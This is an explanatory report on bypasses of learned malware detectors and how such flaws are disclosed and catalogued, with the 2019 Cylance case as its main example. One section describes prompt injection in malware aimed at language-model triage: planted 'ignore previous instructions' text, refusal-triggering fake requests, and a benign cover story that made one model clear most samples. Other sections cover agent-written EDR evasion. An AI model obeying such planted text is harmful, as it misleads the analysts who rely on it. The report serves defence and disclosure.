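# How vulnerabilities in machine-learning security products are disclosed and catalogued

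## Learned malware detectors and the system for reporting security flaws

Antivirus programs, email filters and endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems all have to tell malicious content from harmless content. (An EDR system monitors files and behaviour on a computer, raises alarms and can block or contain an attack.) Many of these products now do part of this sorting with a statistical model trained on large numbers of labelled examples. Such a product, or the component containing the model, is called a learned detector. Like other software, it has weaknesses, and people who find weaknesses in software report them through a loose system of vendors, coordinators and public catalogues. A numbering scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is central to that system. The reporting system developed to deal with programming mistakes, but a learned detector can fail even when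 its code contains none.

### From file to verdict

A detector that examines a file without running it first parses the file's structure and converts it into a list of numbers, called features. The best-known public example is EMBER, a feature format and dataset from 2018 that academic researchers use as a benchmark. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the features for a Windows program include the file's size, the functions it imports from and exports to other programs, and whether it has a signature or debugging information. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to 2,568 numbers per file. This version searches for 76 strings or string patterns that hint at what a program does, and records details of the digital signature, such as whether the certificate is self-signed. Another 88 features record the parser's errors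 and warnings, because malware that its makers have packed or altered after compilation often does not parse cleanly. An email filter similarly extracts features from parts of a message such as the sender, links and wording.

None of these features proves anything alone, so the model weighs them together. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, which builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They ran it for 500 rounds. To score a new file, the model adds up a number from each tree. A higher score means the file more closely resembles the malicious examples in the training data.

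Those examples need labels, which come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues took files from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded files that met neither condition. Agreement among antivirus products is a good working standard for labeling files, but the resulting labels aren't independent of those products.

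A malware detector scores each file and flags those that score at or above a threshold the vendor sets. A false positive is a harmless file that gets flagged, and a false negative is a malicious file that doesn't. Raising the threshold can only reduce false positives and can only add false negatives. With a threshold that flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, the original EMBER model caught just over 92.99% of malicious files. With up to 1% of harmless files flagged, it caught more than 98.2%. Changing the threshold, without retraining the model, therefore cut the share of malicious files missed from about 7% to less than 2%, but produced perhaps ten times as many false positives.

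In practice, a malware detector's scores for malicious and benign files overlap, so it can't eliminate missed malware without raising some false alarms. A legitimate remote-administration tool and spyware may call many of the same functions, and legitimate software companies compress their programs much as malware writers do. Malware also changes after the training data ends. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on files from the twelve weeks after its training period, and it caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate. The test had 303,000 files of each kind, so the classifier missed roughly 16,700 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms.

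A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for most products. On a computer with 200,000 harmless files, it would mean 2,000 false alarms, some for files the computer needs in order to work. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks require rates below 0.1%. To get a rate that low, a vendor has to accept missing more malware.

Some malware is also much harder to detect than average. The same researchers gathered 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, though at least five unrelated products flagged them later. On these files, mixed with the harmless test files, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well it ranks malicious files above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect) was 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of the drop comes from having only a few thousand malicious files among 303,000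 harmless ones, which lowers the measure. But the classifier scored 0.90 on an even smaller group, 2,709 files from malware families missing from its training data, mixed with the same harmless files, so the rest of the drop must come from the 6,315 files themselves.

### The layers around the model

No vendor relies on a single model. Vendors still use signatures, an older technique that matches patterns from known threats, because signatures identify those threats precisely. Heuristic rules and models cover threats that are new or have changed so much that they no longer match a signature.

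According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender Antivirus combines several detection methods on the device with larger models in the cloud. On the device, lightweight models classify files within milliseconds, with specialised models for file types that attackers often abuse, such as Windows programs, Office macros and PDFs. Heuristic rules look for resemblance to known malware. An emulator unpacks compressed programs and observes how they would behave, a memory scanner looks for code that was hidden on disk, and a behaviour monitor watches running processes and blocks certain kinds of activity under fixed rules. When the device encounters an unknown file, it sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to Microsoft's cloud service, where larger models examine it. The device can stop a suspicious file from running for the seconds this takes. The cloud service can also run the file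 in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and check the reputation of associated links, domains and emails. The design dates back to at least 2017, when Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* described tiers of automation and models that evaluate a file in turn.

A product's layers of detection complicate the reporting of weaknesses. A signature, reputation lookup or behaviour rule may still catch a file that scores below the model's threshold, so a researcher who has fooled only the model has not yet shown that the product would let the attack through. A product can also miss a threat because of a rule or exception outside the model, even when the model scored the file correctly. It is often hard to tell from outside the product which layer failed.

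### An ordinary bug, from finder to patch

The reporting system was made for flaws such as the buffer overflow, one of the oldest types of programming error, in which a program writes beyond the memory it has reserved. For example, a researcher might discover that a malformed archive causes a buffer overflow in an antivirus program, and that whoever built the archive can use this to run code on the machine.

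A researcher who finds a flaw could publish it at once, which would warn users but also help attackers before a fix existed. Keeping quiet would leave users exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the two agree when to publish. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) define its purpose as reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being mitigated, and they acknowledge that no formula gets the balance right every time. Their organisation, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since 1988.

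CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, although one person often fills both roles. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The deployer, typically a company's IT department, has to install the patch. A coordinator helps the others when they need it.

Many cases never need an outside coordinator. The researcher writes to the vendor, whose engineers reproduce the flaw, fix the code and settle on a disclosure date. If the vendor doesn't respond, typically for about two weeks, the reporter has reason to contact CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* also mentions other reasons to do so: the flaw affects several vendors, it could do damage on a national scale, or the reporter wishes to stay anonymous.

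CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication for 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though active exploitation can bring the date forward and a flaw that requires changing an established standard can delay it. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts the 45 days from the first attempt to reach the vendor, a small difference that could matter when timing is tight. One or two weeks before the date, CERT/CC shows the vendor and the reporter a draft of its vulnerability note. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its own site and may publish nothing.

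During disclosure, the flaw gets a CVE identifier, the standard public number for one vulnerability in a product. The organisations authorised to assign these identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope has the first opportunity to assign one. That CNA is often the product's own vendor, so the vendor is often the first to decide whether its product has a vulnerability. A buffer overflow leaves little room for dispute, because the program plainly does something its makers never intended.

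On the agreed day, the vendor, the reporter, CERT/CC or sometimes all three publish an advisory that describes the flaw and points to the patch. Deployers then begin what Householder and colleagues call vulnerability management. They can apply a fix, which removes the faulty code, or a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but makes it harder to exploit, for instance by filtering archives before they reach the scanner.

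### The catalogues and who runs them

By this point several labels hang on the same bug, and newcomers tend to confuse them.

| Name | What it provides | Who runs it | In the archive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A unique number and a short public record for one vulnerability | MITRE, a US non-profit, with US government funding; CNAs assign the numbers | The bug's identifier |
| VU# | A CERT/CC vulnerability note with its own number | CERT/CC | A note, if CERT/CC took the case and chose to publish |
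| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A catalogue of types of weakness | MITRE | "Buffer overflow", the cause |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A formula that scores severity from 0 to 10 | FIRST, a global body of incident-response teams | A severity score |
| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | CVE records with added scores, weakness types and product lists | NIST, the US standards institute | An entry, perhaps with the affected versions |

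CVE numbers do not match one to one with VU# numbers, which identify CERT/CC's vulnerability notes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that a note often covers a single CVE identifier, but some cover several and others describe problems outside CVE's scope. A flaw can therefore have an official public advisory without a CVE number.

The CVE programme is less stable than its place in the industry suggests. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the programme's funding was about to run out, and only a late extension kept it going, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* recounts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the programme, now presents itself as its rightful leader.

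The growing number of reports also strains the system. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even though they added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has listed every CVE in the NVD but has given priority for these details to three groups: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one. When a vendor numbers its own flaws, its description and score will therefore more often be the only ones. CISA has since published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data, but Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*,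 found outside experts sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

### Why the number matters

A CVE identifier often determines whether anybody acts on a vulnerability. Many vulnerability scanners detect which version of a program is installed and look that version up. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that identifies a web server as Apache 2.2.31 can immediately report that CVE-2017-9788 affects it. A flaw without a CVE identifier has no entry for the scanner to find. According to Spring and colleagues, the link between product, version and identifier is so central that CVE identifiers drive vulnerability management more than vulnerabilities do.

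Official duties also depend on CVE identifiers. The NVD accepts only flaws that have one, and Spring and colleagues inferred that US rules requiring civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities in effect mean those in the NVD.

CISA (2026) issued the current federal order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, in June 2026. It requires federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities within set times. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Four criteria determine the urgency: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, whether a successful attack gives total rather than partial control, and whether the flaw, identified by its CVE number, is in CISA's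 catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw that meets all four must be fixed within three days, CyberScoop reported. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, set 7 December 2026 as the date by which its matching rules become mandatory.

An agency could answer three of those questions about a flaw with no number, but not the one about the catalogue. To answer the three, it would first have to learn of the flaw from a source other than its scanner.

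### When the error is deliberate

A detector bypass is a way of altering working malware so that a learned detector scores it as harmless even though it still does its damage. The bypass corrupts no memory. The program parses the file, computes a score and compares it with the threshold, as its engineers intended. The resulting classification is wrong, but the vendor chose the threshold knowing that some classifications would be wrong.

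Vendors often call a missed threat a detection gap and update their detection, rather than treat the miss as a flaw in the product. This makes sense, because nobody would gain from numbering every miss as a vulnerability. The test by Joyce and colleagues would have produced about 16,700 of them in one run.

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implied security policy. Buying malware protection surely implies a policy that malware should not run. A repeatable method of evading a detector also differs from an occasional miss, because an attacker can use it to get a chosen file past the detector rather than hope the file is among the few per cent it misses.

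Institutions have treated bypasses of learned malware detectors differently. The current CVE rules advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, with exceptions, while CERT/CC published a vulnerability note in 2019 on a bypass of Cylance's learned antivirus product. Everyone involved accepts that such detectors make mistakes, but they have not settled whether deliberately causing a mistake exploits a vulnerability and, if it does, where in the product that vulnerability lies.

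## How learned detectors are bypassed and how researchers find the weakness

Detector bypasses are easiest to understand with a linear detector, which starts from a fixed number called the bias and adds a weight for each feature it finds in the file. The weights are positive for features more common in malware and negative for features more common in harmless programs.

A detector might have a bias of −1 and flag any file that scores above 0. A malicious program with two suspicious features, weighted +3 and +2, scores −1 + 3 + 2 = 4, so the detector flags it. An attacker then adds content that is common in harmless software. This gives the file two more features, weighted −2.5 and −2, which lower the score to 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the file passes. The program never uses the added content, so the malware runs as it did before.

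The detector let signs of harmlessness cancel signs of harm, which works well unless someone deliberately copies harmless content into a malicious file. Most real detectors aren't linear. In a model built from decision trees, for example, the effect of an addition depends on what else is in the file, so an attacker can't just look up a weight and usually has to experiment.

### Changing the file

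Adding benign content to a malicious file requires little knowledge of the detector. An attacker who has the model can calculate which additions will help most, and one who can only scan files can try additions until the verdict changes. An attacker who can do neither could still copy material from popular programs, without being able to test whether it works. The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus product relied on added benign content.

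Attackers can also alter features that don't affect what the program does, such as its timestamp, debugging information or internal section names. Suppose the +2 in the example came from an odd section name. Renaming the section would cut the score from 4 to 2, and the −2.5 addition alone would then bring it to −0.5. The attacker needs a rough idea of which features the detector uses, which published formats such as EMBER provide. Compressing the program changes many features at once. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, compression was the most consistently effective change in Gym-malware, an early project that trained a program to modify malware by rewarding it for each success.

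Early research on adversarial examples focused mainly on images, where a person usually shouldn't be able to notice the change. Changes to malware can be conspicuous because users don't normally inspect a program's bytes before running it. GAMMA, a tool that inserts pieces of harmless programs into malicious ones, made files more than 1,000% larger on average in one of the datasets from *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. An attacker may prefer a smaller file, but the modified program only has to run and still do its harm.

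*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to modify Android malware to evade a detector and still have it work. Many Android detectors represent an app as a long list of features that are either present or absent. Adding a feature means adding code, which usually leaves the malware working, but removing one may mean deleting code that the malware needs. A researcher who edits only the list can end up with a combination that fools the model but matches no working app.

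A bypass rate is too high if it counts broken programs as successes, and some studies never check whether their modified files work. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* did not check, though it acknowledges that its tools sometimes produce faulty programs. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each of three ways of modifying malware on 48 programs. Two of the methods each left 44 working, and the third left 39.

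### Differences between the detector and the operating system

When Windows runs a program, it sometimes interprets the file's structure differently from the detector's parser. Windows may ignore a damaged field that the parser relies on, or open an archive that the parser can't. The detector then scores something other than what will run, or fails to score the file.

To exploit this, an attacker has to know the file format well and learn how the parser handles unusual files, which they can do by submitting some. They don't need to know anything about the model. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Suman Jana and Vitaly Shmatikov found 45 ways to exploit confusion over file types and structures, and all 36 antivirus scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of them. This class of bypass is the most like an ordinary software bug, because the model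 may be working perfectly on bad input and the vendor can correct the parser's code.

### Copying the model

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from the verdicts or scores it gives. The attacker needs to submit many files and see the results. Scores are more useful than verdicts because they show how close each file came to the threshold. Researchers used scores to copy Proofpoint's email filter, a case covered later. A copy lets the attacker test as many changes as they like without the vendor seeing them, though it doesn't bypass the detector by itself.

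Yang and colleagues showed that plain verdicts can be enough to copy an antivirus product's behavior. They tested ten commercial products and the open-source ClamAV. They scanned altered versions of each malicious file, about 67 scans per file on average, to find which bytes each product's verdict depended on. In 93% of cases there were fewer than 20 such bytes. They then trained one model per product to predict the verdict and the location of those bytes. The models gave the same verdict as the original products on 97.4% of test files. The scanning took about two seconds per file, and most of the products set no strict limit on it.

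The same knowledge can also be used to cause false alarms. When Yang and colleagues inserted the decisive regions into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products began to flag them, at an average rate of 81%. An attacker could conceivably use this technique to make a security product block software that its owner depends on.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also interfere earlier, by getting mislabelled files into a vendor's training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but does need some influence over the training files and their labels. This is possible when labels come from other detectors, as they did for Joyce and colleagues. Someone whose malware still bypassed every product on VirusTotal after 30 days could get it labelled as benign.

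*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a classifier after adding modified malware labelled as harmless, equal to 0.5% of the training data. The share of modified malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The researchers assigned the false labels themselves, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be to get such files into a vendor's collection.

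### Text addressed to a language model

Some security tools now use a language model to examine a suspicious file and explain it to an analyst. The model typically receives text extracted from the file, and an attacker who wrote the file controls much of that text. The attacker can therefore include a message for the model, a technique called prompt injection. To try this, the attacker only needs to know or guess that a language model will read the file.

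Attackers have begun to try prompt injection. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample with text instructing any AI model that read it to ignore its previous instructions. The sample looked like a prototype, and the attempt failed against some models. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the research group SentinelLabs found prompt injection in a Mac backdoor linked to North Korea.

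Another version tries to make the model refuse to analyse the file. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, Markovic (2026) reported one attempt, a malicious script that contained a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker* points out that a scanner refusing to analyse such a file may help the attacker, even though the model never calls the file harmless. By October 2026 there was enough of this activity for Fetterman (2026) to survey it as "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*.

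In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on 50 malicious Windows programs, using their own analysis pipeline built around three language models. They added text that presented the malware as part of a legitimate security product, rather than text that gave the models orders. Security products often monitor the screen or the clipboard, so the added text gave the models an innocent explanation for suspicious functions.

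Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, originally classified 35 of the programs as malicious, but classified 30 of those as benign when the text was added. Direct orders to the model changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, so its resistance to crude prompt injection did not protect it against a plausible story. A prompt telling Gemini to distrust such claims only about halved the number of benign verdicts.

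Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 modified programs benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15, which could lower a file's priority in an analyst's queue. Some of those verdicts may have been just as mild before the programs were modified, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original answers.

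The story also worked less well when it fit the program poorly. On 40 malicious Linux files, many of which resembled software for hijacking internet-connected devices, a similar story about a security product worked on Gemini only 16 times. The Windows version unintentionally caused Microsoft's Windows Defender, which doesn't interpret the story, to miss 10 of the 39 programs it had detected before. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the changes in the files' structure, so here the added text worked like any other added content.

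### How researchers find a bypass

Researchers can reverse engineer the part of a detector that the vendor installs on the customer's computer. Taking that software apart may show them which features it uses, how it weighs them and where the vendor has made exceptions. The work is slow, licence terms often forbid it, and it isn't possible for a model that runs only in the vendor's cloud. But it can show why a bypass works, which a vendor needs to know to repair more than one file's verdict. The researchers who found the Cylance bypass used this method.

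A researcher can also test the product without examining its internals, by changing a file, scanning it, and keeping the changes that help it evade detection. Programs can automate this search, for example by combining the most successful changes from each round or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for every bypass. The search is much easier if the product returns a score, because a lower score shows that a change helped even if the file is still detected. If the product returns only a verdict, the researcher can't distinguish such a change from one that has no effect.

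Researchers can reduce the number of scans needed by training a substitute detector, learning to bypass it, and then trying the results on the real target. This works to the extent that detectors trained on similar files make similar mistakes. McFadden and colleagues tested this method on seven Android detectors from academic research. Their tool was trained on a substitute by reinforcement learning and could then submit each app to the target up to 20 times, seeing only the verdict. When the substitute and the target had the same design, features and training period, but different training files, the tool bypassed the target for 96.6% of apps. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, most of them less closely matched, the average was 78.8%.

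They also ran a version that picked its changes at random, which succeeded for 59.4% of apps across the same pairings. Most of the success therefore came from having a large stock of changes that kept the malware working. Learning which changes to use, and when to submit the result, added about 19 percentage points.

Public contests give everyone the same target and rules. In a 2019 contest connected with the DEF CON hacker conference, entrants had to modify 50 malicious Windows files so that three openly available models wouldn't detect them. The organisers ran the modified files in a sandbox to confirm that they behaved as before. The winner, William Fleshman, got all 50 past all three models. Entrants could examine the models in full, which an attacker facing a commercial product usually can't do.

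### Tests on commercial products

Attacks that work against an open model are often less successful against commercial products. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that MAB-Malware, a tool trained by reinforcement learning, bypassed two open models at rates of 74.4% and 97.7% but commercial antivirus programs at 48.3%. Another such tool, AMG, bypassed the open EMBER model 53.8% of the time. Against commercial products on VirusTotal, it averaged 2.3%, while a version that made random changes reached 11.7%, apparently because the trained version had learned quirks specific to EMBER.

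*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, which collects the AMG figures, also tested five such tools on its own files and found that most of the ten leading antivirus products it selected resisted them well. But a third tool, MalwareTotal, had evasion rates of 92.6% and 98.5% against two commercial products, according to its developers.

In their 2026 test, Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of transfer by building a separate copy of each product. Their test set contained 20,095 malicious files. Using the copies, they changed only the regions of each file on which the verdict appeared to depend, and bypassed the 11 products at an average rate of 83.8%. Rates ranged from 75% to 92%, with Windows Defender at 82%. Two older tools, which used the copies' verdicts but not the locations of these regions, averaged 9.4% and 20.9%.

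These rates are high for mainstream products, but they apply to only one layer of protection. The products scanned the files without running them, so a behaviour monitor or a cloud service might still have caught the malware later. The results are also weak evidence about learned models in particular. Verdicts that depend on a few bytes seem more likely to come from fixed patterns than from a model that weighs thousands of features, and Yang and colleagues describe what they recovered as mostly pattern-based.

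Seven months later, the researchers retested the modified files on the seven products they could still follow, and the average bypass rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points. Routine updates had fixed little of the weakness, though the vendors may not have known about it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutate to Bypass*, tested endpoint products on working computers with behaviour monitoring active. They used a group of language-model agents that wrote programs to deliver a known malicious payload, observed how the product reacted, and revised their approach. The test covered seven products and three payloads, with 30 runs for each combination, or 630 in all. A run succeeded if the payload executed without being blocked or triggering an alert serious enough to prompt an immediate response.

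With the same payload, the agents succeeded in 27 of 30 runs against Windows Defender and 4 of 30 against Bitdefender. The choice of payload could matter as much as the product. A different payload raised the success rate against Bitdefender from 13% to 77%. Elastic's product was the most consistent, stopping at least 23 of the 30 runs with every payload. With only 30 runs behind each rate, a single extra success raises it by more than three points.

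Yuan and colleagues sent their findings and sample programs to all seven vendors. By the time they submitted the paper, two had acknowledged the report and confirmed adding the samples to their detection systems. Vendors usually respond to a detection gap this way, but the agents can write new programs.

A smaller experiment suggests how much this depends on the system around the language model. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes a model that the security company trained with reinforcement learning to write programs that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would miss. The programs raised no alert just over 8% of the time, but the article doesn't give the number tested. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same model, 300 attempts produced 14 programs that compiled, and one of those got past Windows Defender.

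### Why the rates cannot be compared

That last result is 7% of the programs that compiled, or 0.3% of all attempts. Every figure in this section depends on a similar choice of denominator.

| Study | Target | What the attacker could see | What the study counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 11 antivirus products, without running the files | Verdicts | Modified malware no longer flagged | 83.8% on average |
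| Yuan and colleagues | 7 endpoint products on working computers | Alerts and blocks | New programs that ran without a block or serious alert | 13% to 90% |
| McFadden and colleagues | 7 academic Android detectors | Verdicts, up to 20 per app | Modified apps classified as harmless | 78.8% on average |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 language models in the researchers' own pipeline | Nothing before the single attempt on each file | Modified programs called benign | 0% to 86% |

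The usual measure is the bypass rate, the share of samples a detector first caught that it misses after someone modifies them. It excludes samples the detector missed from the start, because those misses reflect the weakness of the model and not the attack. In one dataset from *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, EMBER originally flagged 18,750 of 44,607 malicious files. It missed modified versions of 18,441 of those it had flagged, a bypass rate of 98.4%. Across all modified files in the finished dataset, 92.5% went undetected, but EMBER had already missed 57.9% of the originals.

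The figures from Yuan and colleagues measure how often an attacker with this system would get through. They aren't bypass rates in this sense, because the agents wrote each program from scratch and there was no earlier version for the product to catch. They may be more useful than bypass rates to a company deciding whether to trust a product, but they can't be compared with the 83.8% from Yang and colleagues to show which attack is stronger.

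The same attack can produce very different bypass rates depending on how researchers prepare their data. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it. When they required four, their average bypass rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The stricter rule left out doubtful cases, which made malware easier to recognise and the substitute models better approximations of the targets.

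Comparisons within one study are safer if every method is tested on the same products and files, under the same limits. The gap that Yang and colleagues found between their method and the two older tools is better evidence than any of the three rates alone.

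## The Cylance bypass of 2019: from publication to CERT advisory

On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a way to get most malware past the antivirus product CylancePROTECT. The product's maker, Cylance, had built its business on machine learning, and BlackBerry had bought the company that year for $1.4 billion. In coordinated disclosure the vendor learns of a flaw before the public does, but Cylance says it learned of this one on the day of publication. Cylance, CERT/CC and the US government all had to respond when the flaw was already in the news.

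### Too much credit for resembling a game

Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, and his colleague Shahar Zini wanted to test a vendor that relied almost entirely on machine learning. Cylance's product was easy to download, while CrowdStrike's was harder to get, Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total.

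The two men bought a copy of the product and reverse-engineered it, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). They found that it reduced each file to about 7,000 features, which a neural network combined into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

A second mechanism could then override the network. It compared the file with a few dozen families of programs that Cylance had marked as trusted or malicious, probably to correct mistakes such as false alarms on legitimate software. One of the trusted families was a popular online game. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the researchers decided against imitating the game closely enough to trigger the override, because the comparison covered thousands of features. But they suspected that Cylance had also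 retrained the network to favour programs in the trusted families. The network did give great weight to text from the game. When the researchers added some of that text to a malicious file without changing its code, the score usually went from strongly negative to strongly positive.

As in the previous section's linear example, but on a larger scale, signs of harmlessness outweighed signs of harm. The score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. According to Skylight, the list of exceptions worked as designed, and the researchers mainly used it to work out where to look. The error was in what the network had learned about trusted software.

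Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, which tests malware detectors, called the research impressive but wasn't surprised by the result.

### How many files got through

The reported success rates range from 50% to 100%. Two of these figures appear in the vulnerability note CERT/CC published two weeks later, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

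| Success rate | Reported by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Skylight Cyber | Ten malware programs on a list of the most common in May 2019 |
| About 84% | Vice | 384 malicious files from online collections, with the game's text added |
| 88.54% | Skylight Cyber | The same 384 files, with the text added several times |
| About 85% | CERT/CC | The researchers' result, as CERT/CC repeated it |
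| 50% | Cylance, quoted by CERT/CC | Success in creating a bypass, in Cylance's internal tests |

Skylight's summary gave the result for the 384 files as "close to 90%", which fits the stronger version of the attack, at 88.54% (340 files). SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave the rate as over 83%, which must refer to the simpler version.

The 84% bypass rate would be too high if the product had already missed some of the files before they were modified. The 384 files had an average score of −920 before modification, according to Vice, which gives it as −0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since no file can score below −1,000, at most about 8% of them could have scored above zero. If zero was the cutoff between malicious and safe, excluding those files could lower the rate only to about 83%.

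Cylance's 50% figure is harder to interpret because CERT/CC did not report how many files Cylance tested or how it modified them. Cylance may have used different malware, or counted attempts to construct new bypasses, so its figure doesn't necessarily contradict Skylight's. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. That seems right, because an attacker with a copy of the product can test files first and use only the ones that evade detection.

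### Cylance's response

BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that researchers had found a way to bypass the product's anti-malware component and promised an automatic hotfix within days. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* dates this first statement to 18 July, the day Skylight published.

On Sunday 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) published a longer post saying that Cylance had changed the parser, the model and the set of features. The fix already covered files that the cloud service scored, but the new software for customers' computers would follow "in the next few days". CERT/CC and others date the patch to 21 July, though some computers must have received it later.

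In the same post, Cylance denied that the bypass was universal, describing it as a technique that got past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". The two companies used "universal" differently. Skylight meant that the same added text worked on almost any malicious program, whereas earlier bypasses had usually required separate work for each one. Cylance's denial meant that the technique did not defeat the whole product, which also included memory defence, script control and device control.

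Skylight's researchers ran modified malware on virtual machines with the Cylance product active, and nothing stopped it. Permeh told Vice that the product did contain signatures and fixed rules, but that the model took precedence over them. The model was therefore the most important component. Cylance's post named the other defences but gave no figure for how often they would have stopped a modified file.

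BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported on 6 September that SE Labs, a testing company working at Cylance's request, had modified common malware using Skylight Cyber's techniques and others, and that the latest version of CylancePROTECT had blocked every variation. The next day Skylight announced that its bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Skylight had not been able to check the enterprise edition, which SE Labs had tested, so both claims could be true.

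### The vulnerability note

CERT/CC published its note, VU#489481, on 1 August. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote it, warned that unsophisticated attackers could use the flaw on any malicious program they had, without rewriting it.

They attributed the flaw to the model's over-reliance on specific details, which they called a common weakness of machine-learning algorithms, so they did not expect an easy solution. They wrote that Cylance's patch should block the particular text Skylight had used and make similar techniques harder to find, but that the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to manipulate the score. They advised customers to apply the patch and add other layers of detection, for example on the email server or web proxy. They told developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules, and to test their models with publicly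 available attack tools.

The note also contains a statement from Cylance, which describes the vulnerability as "fully remediated". Spring and Householder thought it unclear whether the patch protected against all similarly easy methods. Cylance could fairly regard the reported bypass as closed, while CERT/CC was asking whether somebody else could repeat Skylight's work and find another. Fixing a buffer overflow usually stops both the reported attack and similar ones, since correcting the faulty line of code removes the flaw for every attacker, but removing some features from a model leaves thousands of others that might allow a new bypass.

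Spring and Householder warned that Skylight's way of finding out which features a product relies on would likely also work on other security products that use machine learning. They did not suggest that text from the same game would fool a competitor's model. Ashkenazy similarly told SearchSecurity that products from Deep Instinct or Endgame might be susceptible to the same process, "but probably not the exact same method", and that Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on their models to be at risk.

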